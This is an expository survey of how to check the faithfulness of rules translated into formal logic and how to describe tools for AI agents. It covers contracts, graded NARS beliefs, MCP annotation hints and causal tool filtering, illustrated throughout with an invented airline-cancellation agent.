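The compiler handles only some forms of logic, and it forces a few others into a form that ONA can run. The table shows four of its patterns applied to invented airline rules.

| Rule in English | Rules after compilation | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| If a flight is cancelled or overbooked, its passengers get a voucher | Cancelled → voucher; overbooked → voucher | None |
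| If a flight is cancelled, its passengers get a refund and a meal | Cancelled → refund; cancelled → meal | None |
| If a flight is cancelled, its passengers get a refund or a new seat | Cancelled → refund; cancelled → new seat | Passengers now get both |
| Anyone with a passport or an identity card, but not both, needs a second check | Passport → no card; card → no passport; passport → second check; card → second check | Nobody can now hold both documents |

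Gabriel and Wang note that the third pattern strengthens the original. The fourth does too, because the English rule left open whether a passenger could hold both documents. Questions can also change in translation. If the compiler cannot turn a compound question into Narsese, it keeps only the first simple part. "Will the passenger get a refund and a meal?" could become "Will the passenger get a refund?", and the answer may be yes even if the passenger gets no meal.

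The benchmark cannot be used to measure how often such changes matter, because Gabriel and Wang kept a problem only if its compiled program, when run in ONA, produced the gold label (the correct answer supplied with the original problem). The compiler therefore gets all 1,000 problems in the set right, whatever its success rate on new ones. The selection also favours the kinds of sentences that the compiler handles well.

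A wrong translation can also pass the filter by chance. Suppose the compiler distorts 200 of 1,000 problems, and half of the distorted programs still produce the right label. The filter then keeps 900 problems, and one in nine has a bad translation. The filter is weakest on problems whose gold label is Uncertain, because a program that produces no answer passes. In Jasiah's problem, for example, the answer would still have been Uncertain if the compiler had garbled or dropped the rule about artistic people.

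The filter also cannot test translation from English to logic, because each problem comes with its formulas. The small model that Gabriel and Wang trained on the data skips the formulas and predicts the label directly. Brady's experiments don't test this translation either. Brady's DriftScript is a more readable language that compiles to Narsese. In 12 programs, it made the engine produce exactly the same output as hand-written Narsese. This is good evidence that the compiler works, but a person who already knew the intended meaning wrote both versions.

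### Valid statements that mean the wrong thing

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the text it came from. As with theorems in Lean, a verifier can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification is faithful. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

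Amster and colleagues assembled 182 pairs of descriptions and specifications with deliberate mismatches, and the verifier accepted the program in every case. They chose the mismatches to pass verification, so this result does not show how common the problem is. An earlier benchmark they cite provides better evidence. Its creators read their specifications by hand and judged about a tenth to be too weak and a further sixth to be poor translations of the task.

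The easiest remedy is to run the formal version on cases with known answers, including wrong answers it must reject, such as an empty list given as the sorted form of 3, 1, 2. Amster and colleagues cite a study in which a language model acting as judge missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that such tests caught. But the tests cover only the cases someone included. Gabriel and Wang's filter is a test of this kind with only one question per problem, which is why so many faulty versions can pass it.

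Back-translation needs no test cases. In *claimcheck*, one model describes the formal statement in English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares that description with the request. The request is hidden from the first model because the model tends to repeat it. When the first model could see the request, the share of faulty statements that the system caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

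They scored the method by macro recall, the average of the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0% in four formal languages, and back-translation added 8.2 to 9.8 points. Giving the single model a list of harmless rewordings and common errors cut that gain by about half. Most of the remaining gain came from rejecting fewer faithful statements. In Lean, the method caught 88.4% of faulty statements, while the single model with the list caught 95.9%, so the method is the worse choice there if a missed error does serious harm. The strongest judge they tried gained almost nothing from a version of the method. In an earlier study they cite, of model-written Lean statements, back-translation did worse than direct comparison.

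*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a second translation into logic so that a solver can compare the two logical versions. A model formalises a rule, translates the result back into English and formalises that English. The solver searches for a case where the two versions give different results. If one version allows cancellation "under 24 hours" after booking and the other "within 24 hours", the solver can return a booking that is exactly 24 hours old.

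On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, the two versions agreed 44.7% to 67.1% of the time, depending on the model and the area of law. Amrollahi and colleagues then had a model find the faulty step and repair it. Agreement rose to about 85% in both areas when Claude did all the work, and to 90.7% and 94.7% when GPT-5.2 translated and Claude only diagnosed the errors.

Two formal versions of a rule can agree and still be unfaithful to it, since both can leave out the same condition. The researchers used a separate language model to look for changes of meaning between the original rule and the English back-translation. It flagged changes 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formal versions disagreed, so the solver's verdict is informative. But it also flagged about 16% of the rules whose formal versions agreed. Some of those flags are probably false alarms, because this is a general-purpose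 model with known biases.

Another approach builds the checks into the translator. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, trained a model to translate mathematical problems into Lean and to call two tools. One runs the Lean compiler and returns any errors. The other uses two language models to check whether the formal statement matches the problem, and passes it only if both find that it does. The translator revises its statement until it passes both checks or runs out of attempts.

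On CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, 23.7% of statements passed both checks when the model had no tools, 41.7% when it had only the compiler, and 65.4% when it had both tools. Because the consistency check was also used for grading, these results may overstate how much it helped. Human experts found that 90% of the full system's statements on a sample of these problems were valid Lean, but only 49% were faithful. That is still more than twice the best earlier system's 22%. On easier competition problems, the experts judged 95% to be faithful.

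The two judges' error rates help explain the gap. In a test with subtly altered statements, each model alone accepted 8% to 10% of the wrong ones. Together they accepted 5.8%, but they also rejected 40% of the correct ones. If half of a translator's statements are correct, these rates mean that about 9% of the accepted statements are wrong. If only a fifth are correct, the share rises to 28%, so the judges' approval is less reliable on problems where the translator makes more mistakes.

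*PCRLLM* checks the reasoning that follows translation. A language model reads a problem in English and answers in small steps. For each step, it writes two premises, the inference rule, the conclusion and the truth value. For instance, the deduction rule gives "a robin is an animal" from "a robin is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". A reasoning engine works out every conclusion that NARS's logic allows from the stated premises and grades the model's step against them.

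Li and colleagues tried this with small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on two-step problems, using 100 training examples and 100 test problems. Larger models did better, and combining the best steps of three models helped further. But in many settings, no more than a fifth of the answers counted as valid, even under fairly loose grading. A missing bracket was enough to spoil an otherwise good answer. These results are weak evidence of what much larger models could do.

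The engine also cannot trace a premise back to the problem text, and a larger model would not remove this limitation. If an airline's core wrote the premise "the return flight has not flown", the engine would accept a correct deduction from it even if no tool had returned that fact. Li and colleagues leave it to the user to accept or reject each premise.

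## Describing a tool by its preconditions and effects

The input schema for the airline's cancel tool requires one argument, a reservation code such as K7PQ2M. A call with that code passes validation regardless of how old the booking is or whether the customer is already in the air. The schema specifies how to call the tool, but not when a call will work, when the airline permits it, or what it will change.

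A stricter schema doesn't help much. In the Model Context Protocol, an input schema covers only the parameters of a call, so it can limit their values but can't check them against the airline's database. A developer could require the booking's age as a second argument, with a maximum of 24 hours. But the core would supply that age, and if it had confused a seat change with the original booking, it would enter 5 hours and the call would pass. The developer could also put the rule in the tool's description, where the core may follow it but ordinary software can't check it. Or the tool could reject forbidden cancellations with an error. That check is worth building, but a core that learns the rule only from the error can't plan around it.

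Developers can record the missing information as a contract, a belief or a hint. A tool contract states preconditions and effects in a form that software can check. A tool belief is a revisable judgement, held with some degree of confidence, that a call will have a certain effect under certain conditions. A hint is a short label, such as "read-only", that the developer attaches to the tool.

### Contracts

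The standard format for contracts comes from robot planning. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a program to plan how a robot moves around and rearranges objects. The program represents the world as a set of logical statements. It describes each action by a precondition, an add list of statements the action makes true, and a delete list of statements to remove. Fikes and Nilsson later noted that planning research frequently built on this representation for many years.

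Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, give the example of a robot that pushes an object through a door from one room to another. The robot and the object must both be in the first room, and the door must connect the two rooms. The action deletes the two statements that place the robot and the object in the first room and adds two that place them in the second. It doesn't delete the statement about the door, so that statement stays.

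The airline's cancel tool looks like this in the same format:

```
cancel(b)
  precondition:  active(b), unflown(b), recent(b)
  delete:        active(b)
  add:           cancelled(b)
```

Here b stands for any booking, unflown(b) means that none of its flights has flown, and recent(b) means that it is under 24 hours old. Let s be the set of facts before the call, and let a be an action whose preconditions are all in s. The set of facts after the call is then

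s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

The program removes every fact on the delete list from s, then adds every fact on the add list. Suppose the customer has a second booking, R3TX8B, and s contains active(K7PQ2M), unflown(K7PQ2M), recent(K7PQ2M) and active(R3TX8B). Applying cancel(K7PQ2M) removes active(K7PQ2M), adds cancelled(K7PQ2M) and leaves the other three facts in place.

The delete list should also include facts that might have become false. If the core noted earlier that a flight had three free seats, the cancellation may have changed that number, so the contract should delete it and let the core query the database again. The same applies to facts derived from other facts. For example, the statement that two passengers sit together depends on both their seats, so it becomes invalid when either one moves. Nilsson and Fikes handled this by storing each derived statement with the basic ones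 it depends on.

All of this happens in the planner's model of the world. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish the operator, which the planner applies to its model, from the routine that moves the robot. In the airline example, software can therefore work through a plan of five calls, find that the fourth call's preconditions aren't met, and reject the plan before anyone loses a booking.

Programmers have a closely related notation. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. A tool call is a program too, so the airline could write:

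active(b) ∧ unflown(b) ∧ recent(b) {cancel(b)} cancelled(b)

These triples are mainly used to join calls together. Under Hoare's rule of composition, if P {Q₁} R₁ and R₁ {Q₂} R both hold, then P {Q₁; Q₂} R holds. If the refund tool requires a cancelled booking and produces a refunded one, the two triples prove that "cancel, then refund" turns an eligible booking into a refunded one, without anyone having to re-examine either tool's code. If the airline replaces its cancellation service, every such proof stays valid as long as the new service satisfies the same triple.

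A triple covers only calls that finish, since Hoare's reading of the notation includes the condition "provided that the program successfully terminates". If the cancel call times out, the triple guarantees nothing. The booking may still be active, or the airline may have cancelled it and the reply may have been lost. The host has to look up the booking before it tries anything else.

The three preconditions in the airline's contract also differ in kind. The tool needs an active booking to work at all, because otherwise there is nothing to cancel. But it would cancel a booking that is 30 hours old, and only the airline's policy forbids this. This distinction matters when a system learns about its tools from experience.

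### What stays the same and what might go wrong

A person can easily see that cancelling K7PQ2M leaves R3TX8B alone, but in classical logic this doesn't follow from the statement that the cancel tool cancels the booking it receives. The statement would still be true if the tool cancelled every other booking as well. The difficulty of stating what an action does not change is called the frame problem.

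The most direct solution is to write a frame axiom for each case, such as "if a booking is active and the airline cancels a different booking, the first one is still active". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* points out that M actions and N properties need almost M × N such axioms, because most actions leave most properties unchanged. For an airline agent with 13 tools and 50 kinds of fact, that could mean over 600 statements, nearly all of them trivial. Using them also takes time. An earlier system by the computer scientist Cordell Green might have to prove, after every move of the robot, that a box was still where it had been.

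STRIPS replaces the frame axioms with a convention that everything not named in the effects stays as it was, which is why the contract for the cancel tool could be so short. Hoare's triples have no such convention, so if the refund tool also requires a payment card on file, the cancel tool's postcondition has to include that the card is still on file. Otherwise the composition rule doesn't apply.

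The convention fails when the list of effects is incomplete. Suppose the airline's system automatically cancels a baby's ticket when it cancels the parent's, and the contract doesn't mention this. The planner will then treat the baby's ticket as active, and every later step that depends on it will be wrong. Facts can also change without any call. A booking that is 23 hours and 50 minutes old is recent when the core makes its plan but may not be when the host runs the last step, so the host should check such conditions again just before the call.

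Preconditions are hard to list in full, which is known as the qualification problem. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Anyone can keep adding such conditions, and the rule becomes almost impossible to apply long before it is complete. Similarly, the cancel tool needs not only an active booking but also a working database, a login that hasn't expired, no other agent editing the same record and, for some tickets, a reply from a partner airline.

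McCarthy proposed that a program should conclude that a tool can do its job unless something prevents it, and assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. For the cancel tool, the rule would be that b is cancelled after the call unless some z satisfies prevents(z, cancel(b)). Separate statements list the known obstacles, for example that an expired login prevents any cancellation, so developers can add a new obstacle without rewriting the main rule. A new fact may also force the program to withdraw a conclusion, whereas in classical logic extra premises can only add conclusions.

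Assuming that a condition holds when there is no known obstacle is sensible for conditions that a call needs in order to work. If the login has expired, the call fails and the core can log in again. The same assumption is dangerous for conditions that determine whether a call is allowed. If the flight-status tool is down and the core has no information about the outbound flight, the assumption would let the core cancel a trip that may be half flown. For these conditions, the contract should require positive evidence and treat a missing answer as a refusal.

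### Beliefs

NARS can learn and correct its description of a tool. In NARS, an operation is an event that the system can bring about by running the associated code. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) describes an interface through which a user, or the system itself, can register external operations while the system is running. The system then usually has to learn each operation's preconditions and consequences gradually, but developers can register an operation with some initial knowledge.

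What the system knows about an operation takes the form of an implication: if a condition holds and the operation follows, then a consequence follows. For the cancel tool, in slightly simplified Narsese, this is:

```
<(&/, <$b --> [active]>, <(*, {SELF}, $b) --> ^cancel>)
    =/> <$b --> [cancelled]>>.
```

The symbol `&/` joins events in the order they happen, `=/>` is an "if–then" whose second part comes later, `{SELF}` is the system, and `$b` is any booking. If the system has the goal that K7PQ2M be cancelled, it can use this belief to reason backwards to the goal of having an active booking and calling the tool on it. The belief resembles a STRIPS action with one precondition and one addition, but it also has a truth value, which changes with the evidence.

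The truth value consists of the two numbers that every NARS belief carries: the frequency f = w⁺ / w, which is the positive share of all the evidence w, and the confidence. The general formula for confidence is

c = w / (w + k)

The constant k, which is at least 1, sets how quickly confidence grows. Its default is 1, as in the formula Li and colleagues used. Confidence, c, is the amount of evidence so far divided by what the total would be after k more pieces. After ten uses of a tool, c is 10/11 if k is 1 but only 10/20 if k is 10. Brady's engine makes decisions using the expectation, e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5.

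Suppose the system counts a call as a success if the booking shows as cancelled afterwards. The table gives the truth value for several records, with k = 1.

| Record of the cancel tool | f | c | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 use | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 9 successes in 10 uses | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| The same, then 5 failures | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 900 successes in 1,000 uses | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
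| The same, then 5 failures | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

The first two rows show why the system doesn't decide by frequency alone. A tool that worked the only time it was used has a frequency of 1.00, but the tool with nine successes in ten uses has a higher expectation. The other rows show why a belief needs two numbers, as Wang (2011) argues. The frequency is 0.90 after both ten uses and a thousand, but five more failures reduce it to 0.60 in the first case and hardly change it in the second. A system that stored only the frequency couldn't calculate how much to revise it after those failures.

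The five failures also raise the confidence from 0.91 to 0.94, even though they make the tool look much worse. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a page of Wang's Temple University course notes, explains that high confidence makes a belief less sensitive to new evidence but doesn't mean that the frequency is closer to a true probability.

With k = 1, the expectation is equal to a standard estimate from statistics. Substituting the definitions of f and c gives

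e = (w⁺ + ½) / (w + 1)

This is the posterior mean under a Beta(½, ½) prior, so a statistician who starts from that prior and treats every call as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success gets the same number. For 9 successes in 10 uses, it is 9.5/11, or 0.86. The match covers only simple counting. NARS also derives beliefs from other beliefs, and *NARS as an AGI* maintains that the system's truth values are related to probability but can't be reduced to it.

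The system combines old and new evidence with a rule called revision, which adds the two together and so requires that they not overlap. If the host's log and a customer's complaint both report the same failed cancellation, adding them would count one failure twice. When evidence overlaps like this, Wang and colleagues have the system choose the better-supported belief instead.

Revision ignores the order of the evidence, which is a weakness when a tool changes. Five failures in a row after nine successes probably mean that something has broken, but the truth value would be the same if the failures had been scattered over the whole record. NARS has a partial remedy, a mental operation for doubting a belief, which lowers the belief's confidence, but something has to trigger it at the right moment. If the system detects a change to the booking system and reduces the confidence of the 9-in-10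 belief from 0.91 to 0.50, which is equivalent to keeping one use's worth of evidence, the same five failures bring the expectation down to 0.20 instead of 0.59.

It may also be that the tool works perfectly on the airline's own tickets and that all six failures involved tickets from a partner airline. Two narrower beliefs would then describe the tool much better. The one about the airline's own tickets has 9 successes in 9 uses and an expectation of 0.95, while the one about partner tickets has 0 successes in 6 uses and an expectation of 0.07. The single belief, at 0.59, is a poor guide to either case. The accuracy of a graded belief therefore depends on its conditions, and finding the right ones is a large part of learning a tool's description from traces.

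### Does a belief avoid the frame problem?

Temple University's *Goal and Operation*, part of Wang's notes on NARS, claims that the logic "does not suffer from the Frame Problem" because it doesn't attempt to specify an operation's conditions and consequences completely.

This is correct for the narrow problem, because NARS needs no frame axioms. After it cancels K7PQ2M, its belief that R3TX8B is active stays in memory with the same evidence, and the system can use it until something contradicts it. But this gives NARS no great advantage, because STRIPS also avoids frame axioms with a one-line convention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

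Philosophers have described a wider version of this, the problem of how a system can know which of its beliefs to reconsider after it acts. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It should update its belief about where the cup is, and about where a spoon is if there's one in the cup, but it can't re-examine everything it knows each time it moves.

NARS has this problem as much as any other system. Suppose it has reserved a boarding lift for passenger 12 and then cancels the passenger's trip. It should now release the lift, but it will do so only if it combines the cancellation and the reservation in the same line of inference. It selects what to process partly at random, according to priority. If it assigns priorities well, it will usually make the connection. Nothing guarantees this, and Wang doesn't suggest otherwise, since the design assumes that the system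 never has enough knowledge or time.

The incomplete description helps more with the qualification problem. McCarthy thought probabilities couldn't solve it, because people settle on the normal case before it occurs to them to assign a probability to a missing oar or a sea monster. This objection has less force against NARS, which doesn't need a list of possible obstacles. If an expired login or a locked record makes one call in ten fail, the frequency falls to 0.9, even if the system has no concept of a login.

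A correct contract gives the exact state after every call, but a belief gives only an expectation, so nobody can use beliefs to calculate a plan's result with certainty. The chance that the whole plan succeeds also falls with each added call that might fail. If five calls each succeed with probability 0.86, and the failures are independent, the plan succeeds a little under half the time. Such a plan may still be worth trying when the steps are searches that the system can repeat, but it is too unreliable to support a promise to a customer.

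The system also can't learn what is forbidden from outcomes alone. Suppose three of the nine successful cancellations involved bookings more than 24 hours old. Each one counts as positive evidence, so the system correctly learns that the tool works on old bookings. Only somebody who knows the airline's policy can add the rule that the tool must not be used on them, because more experience with the tool will never reveal it.

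### Hints

Most tools that language models use today come with neither a full contract nor a graded belief. They may have annotations, a small set of labels that the Model Context Protocol introduced in March 2025. Four of these are true-or-false labels that describe the tool's behaviour. The table defines them, following the protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, and gives suitable values for the cancel tool.

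| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Cancel tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change its environment | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, and not just additions | True | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | True |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with an unpredictable or changing set of outside entities, as a web search does | True | False |

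`idempotentHint` is set to true here on the assumption that a second call does nothing because the booking is already cancelled. The host can then safely repeat a call that timed out. If every call also triggers a refund, `idempotentHint` should be false, because a retry could refund the customer twice.

By default, a host should assume that a tool without annotations can change things, destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post from March 2026, many servers provide no annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply these defaults. The protocol's own example server had annotated only one of its 18 tools until May, when a contribution by olaservo (2026), *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, covered the rest.

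Annotations are much less expressive than contracts. They can mark the cancel tool as destructive, but they can't state the 24-hour rule. They also describe each tool in isolation, while the danger often comes from a combination of tools. For example, a tool that searches private emails is riskier in a session that also has a tool for sending data out.

A more basic problem is that a tool's developer may be careless or dishonest. A tool labeled read-only can still delete the user's files. When the designers discussed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring hosts to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server, and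 letting each host decide which servers to trust.

The rule makes sense because hosts most often use hints to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. A host that relies on a false "read-only" label won't ask before running a tool that can make changes. A warning label from an untrusted server does no such harm, but it adds little because tools are already treated as unsafe by default.

Hints are more useful when one organisation runs both the host and the server. An airline, for example, can reasonably trust its own labels and let its look-up tool run without confirmation. Hosts can also turn hints into firm rules. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, that blocks every tool a given app labels as destructive. The setting always blocks tools with that label, but it misses destructive tools that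 are mislabelled.

The maintainers write, "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." They argue that if a proposed annotation would be useful only when true, it should instead be a contract, enforced by the software that authorises or runs the calls. For example, a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should come from network controls or a sandbox. By this standard, even the STRIPS description of the cancel tool becomes a contract only when the host reads the booking's age from the database and blocks any call that fails the precondition.

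Such a description can go in `_meta`, a field of the protocol's tools where developers can store their own information. An airline that controls both sides could put the preconditions there and program its host to check them. Other hosts would ignore the field, so this works only within the airline's own system.

The set of annotations may grow. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI. There were six by the time the Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations wrote its mission statement. The group is also considering annotations that a tool would attach to its results, or that would be determined when a call runs. Determining them at that point would suit a tool that both displays and cancels bookings, since no fixed label is right for both actions. The Model Context Protocol's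 *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the four hints in the July revision.

### Choosing a description for each tool

A tool needs a contract if a call to it can do something that the airline can't undo, or can undo only at great cost. The developer writes down the conditions under which the call is allowed, and the host checks them against data that it reads itself. The contract has to list everything that would make a successful call unacceptable, but not everything that could make the call fail. The first list is usually much shorter and already in the airline's policy.

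The developer can then consider how well anyone knows the tool's behaviour. The airline's own look-up tool is predictable, so keeping statistics on it would add little. A partner's booking service may fail on certain tickets or change without notice, so a belief is more useful than a fixed description that soon goes out of date. Learning a belief requires a way to observe whether each call succeeded, and enough calls to learn from. A language-model agent can use beliefs too, because the host can keep the counts and calculate the expectation in a few lines of code.

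Hints come last because they take almost no effort to add. The developer should set all four on every tool, so that hosts can show users what the tool does and use the hints as one input to their policies. The result for the airline might look like this.

| Tool | Contract | Belief | Use of hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up reservation | Caller may see this booking | None needed | Run without confirmation |
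| Has it flown? | None beyond the schema | How often the status matches the actual departure | Run without confirmation |
| Cancel reservation | Active, unflown, under 24 hours old | How often it completes, by type of ticket | Warn the user first |
| Book a partner's hotel | Customer has agreed to the price | How often the booking is honoured | Display only, as the partner runs the server |

A tool with several descriptions also needs an order of precedence among them. A high expectation of success must never override a failed precondition. Even if the cancel tool has worked a thousand times, the agent must not use it on the 30-hour booking. A low expectation, however, can reasonably stop a call that the contract allows. If cancellations of partner tickets have failed six times out of six, the agent should pass the seventh customer to a member of staff.

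## Choosing tools and putting calls in order

A contract determines whether the airline permits a particular call. An agent with several hundred tools must first find the right one, and it must also make its calls in an order that works. For example, it has to look up a booking's age before it can cancel the booking.

### What a long menu costs

A long list of tool definitions fills the model's context before the customer writes anything. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens for 58 tools from five common servers, and its staff have seen definitions reach 134,000. Long lists also make mistakes more likely, especially between tools with similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. According to Anthropic's current documentation page *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50.

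With tool search, the core starts with a search tool and the few tools it uses most. When it needs another, it searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the rest, and the software adds the best matches (five by default) to the conversation. This typically saves over 85% of the tokens used for tool definitions. In Anthropic's internal tests, it also raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a saving of 47% of all tokens on 250 tasks with 36 servers, but no change in accuracy. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but for newer models the main benefit of loading fewer tools seems to be saving tokens rather than improving accuracy.

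A short list of tools doesn't prevent every wrong choice either. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in 198 wrong picks by three small open models. In 80% of these failures, the model gave the correct tool more attention than any other but still called a different one. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed only 18% of the failures.

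### Retrieval by similarity

Most search systems rank tools by how closely their descriptions match a request. They may count shared words, usually with a formula called BM25, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. PayPal combines the two. Saha, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway*, report that this cut its tool definitions from 140,200 tokens to 1,300.

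A task often needs several tools, but the request describes only the last one. "Cancel my trip" resembles the description of the cancel tool, but not the description of the tool that computes hours. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) therefore count a search as complete only if its top ten results include every tool the task needs. They work at Arcade, which sells a tool recommendation system. On a public benchmark with 44,453 tools, their system's search was complete for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25. Of 1,181 tools in Arcade's own toolkits, 504 need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

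An agent can do better than this by searching for each step separately. In 304 of 327 simulated office sessions with 100 tools, the agent's first round of searches found every required tool. Partee and colleagues blame the ranking for only one of the 24 tools it missed. The agent had not searched for the steps that needed the other 23.

In the same sessions, search reduced costs by a smaller percentage than it reduced tokens. It cut input tokens by 17% with one coding agent and 40% with another, but the bills fell by only 5.5% and 21.8%, because model providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for text they have recently processed. In Arcade's cost model, search becomes cheaper than a fixed list at about 25 to 28 tools.

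The designer also has to decide how many search results to show the model. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program to choose the length of the list for each request. With these lists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. A fixed list of five leaves out any tool that the search ranks sixth or lower. On the largest collection of tools, though, the fixed list included the right tool slightly more often overall, 64.7% of the time compared with 61.9%.

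### Causal filtering, step by step

The host can instead filter tools by their preconditions and effects. If it uses preconditions alone, it shows only the tools that could run now, which hides the cancel tool until the agent has what it needs to call it. But many tools that could run are of no use. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes a stricter filter, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF), which shows only a tool whose effects the task needs next.

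CMTF describes a task with state variables, each a piece of information or a result that the system either has or lacks. A tool's contract lists the variables it requires, R, and the variables it produces, E. If the airline's flight-status tool checks all the flights in a booking at once, the airline's contracts might look like this.

| Tool | Requires | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Look up reservation | Reservation code | Booking time, flights |
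| Has it flown? | Flights | Flight status |
| Hours since | Booking time | Booking age |
| Cancel reservation | Reservation code, flight status, booking age | Cancellation |
| Email itinerary | Reservation code | Sent itinerary |
| Cancel hotel | Hotel code | Hotel cancellation |

1. The filter starts with the set of variables it has, s, and a goal, g. Here s contains only the reservation code and g contains the cancellation.

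2. It builds a dependency graph. A tool can run if all of R is in s, and running it leads to the new state s ∪ E. The filter tries every possible first call, then every possible second call, and so on, until it reaches a state that contains g. The shortest path here has four calls: look up the reservation, check the flights, compute the hours and cancel.

3. It shows the core only the first tool on that path, which Babu and Iyer call the next-step frontier. The core fills in the arguments and makes the call.

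4. It adds the tool's products to s and searches again.

The flight check and the hours calculation could come in either order, and the filter uses a fixed rule to break such ties. The next table compares the menus the three kinds of filter might produce at each step.

| New since the last step | Similar to "cancel my trip" | Could run now | Needed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation code | Cancel reservation, cancel hotel, look up reservation | Look up reservation, email itinerary | Look up reservation |
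| Booking time, flights | Same | The same, plus has it flown? and hours since | Has it flown? |
| Flight status | Same | Same | Hours since |
| Booking age | Same | The same, plus cancel reservation | Cancel reservation |

The filter tracks whether the system has a piece of information, not what the information is. If the status tool returns "flown", the system has the flight status, so the filter eventually offers the cancel tool. The host's own contract check still has to block that call. Variables also never leave s, because CMTF has no equivalent of the delete list in STRIPS, so an hour-old count of free seats stays in s as if it were new.

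The shortest path also skips every check that isn't a precondition. In Babu and Iyer's example, a user asks an assistant to move a dentist's appointment to 4 pm. CMTF finds the appointment and then changes it. The benchmark treats the tool that checks availability as a distraction, although a careful human assistant would probably check whether 4 pm was free.

### What the benchmark can and cannot show

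Babu and Iyer tested the filter on 102 calendar, email and file tasks with 100 invented tools. Four models attempted every task with each kind of menu.

| Menu | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tools shown per step | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 83% | 1.25 | 100 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 61% | 2.36 | 5 | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 72% | 1.93 | 10 | 5,039 |
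| Tools that could run now | 65% | 1.98 | 5.73 | 4,354 |
| All tools on the shortest path | 99% | 0.03 | 1.90 | 2,555 |
| CMTF | 99% | 0.01 | 1 | 2,405 |

The table shows that a short menu can be worse than a long one if it leaves out the right tool. It is weaker evidence for CMTF itself, because the filter received the correct goal and correct contracts. It had worked out the sequence before the model did anything, and the model had one tool to choose from. The keyword menus are also a crude form of retrieval, since the agent could not search for each step. Every tool returned a prepared answer, so the test doesn't show what happens when a tool fails, a contract is wrong or a request has no clear end state. Babu and Iyer acknowledge these limits and suggest adding recovery tools to the menu when a call fails.

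The benefit also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion rate rose from 48% to 94%, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even when given all 100 tools. Its main gain was a drop in token use, from 24,858 per task to 1,819.

In *ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), a harder test, models completed 85.7% of tasks with CMTF and 32.1% with the full menu. Completion with the menu showing the whole causal path fell from 99% to 24%, but the definition of that menu had changed. It now included tools on any valid path, about 26 per step, where the earlier version had shown about two. The drop therefore doesn't prove that seeing the next few steps harms a model. Results with CMTF ranged from 62% for Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. Because CMTF shows one tool at a time, this variation probably has little to do with choosing among tools. Babu and Iyer list call formatting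 and refusals among the things that vary between models.

### When the goal is a guess

CMTF needs a goal such as "cancelled", but customers write things like "I can't make Tuesday's flight, please sort it out." Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, add a step that infers the goal. A model lists the possible end states, in the same variables that the contracts use, with a confidence for each. If p₁ is the highest confidence and p₂ the next, the system asks the user a question when

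p₁ < τ or p₁ − p₂ < δ

Suppose the model gives 0.48 to moving the booking and 0.42 to cancelling it, and the developer has set τ to 0.6 and δ to 0.2. Under both tests, the system should ask the customer a question. It treats the question as a tool that requires an ambiguous goal and produces a specified one, and it shows the core no other tool until the customer answers.

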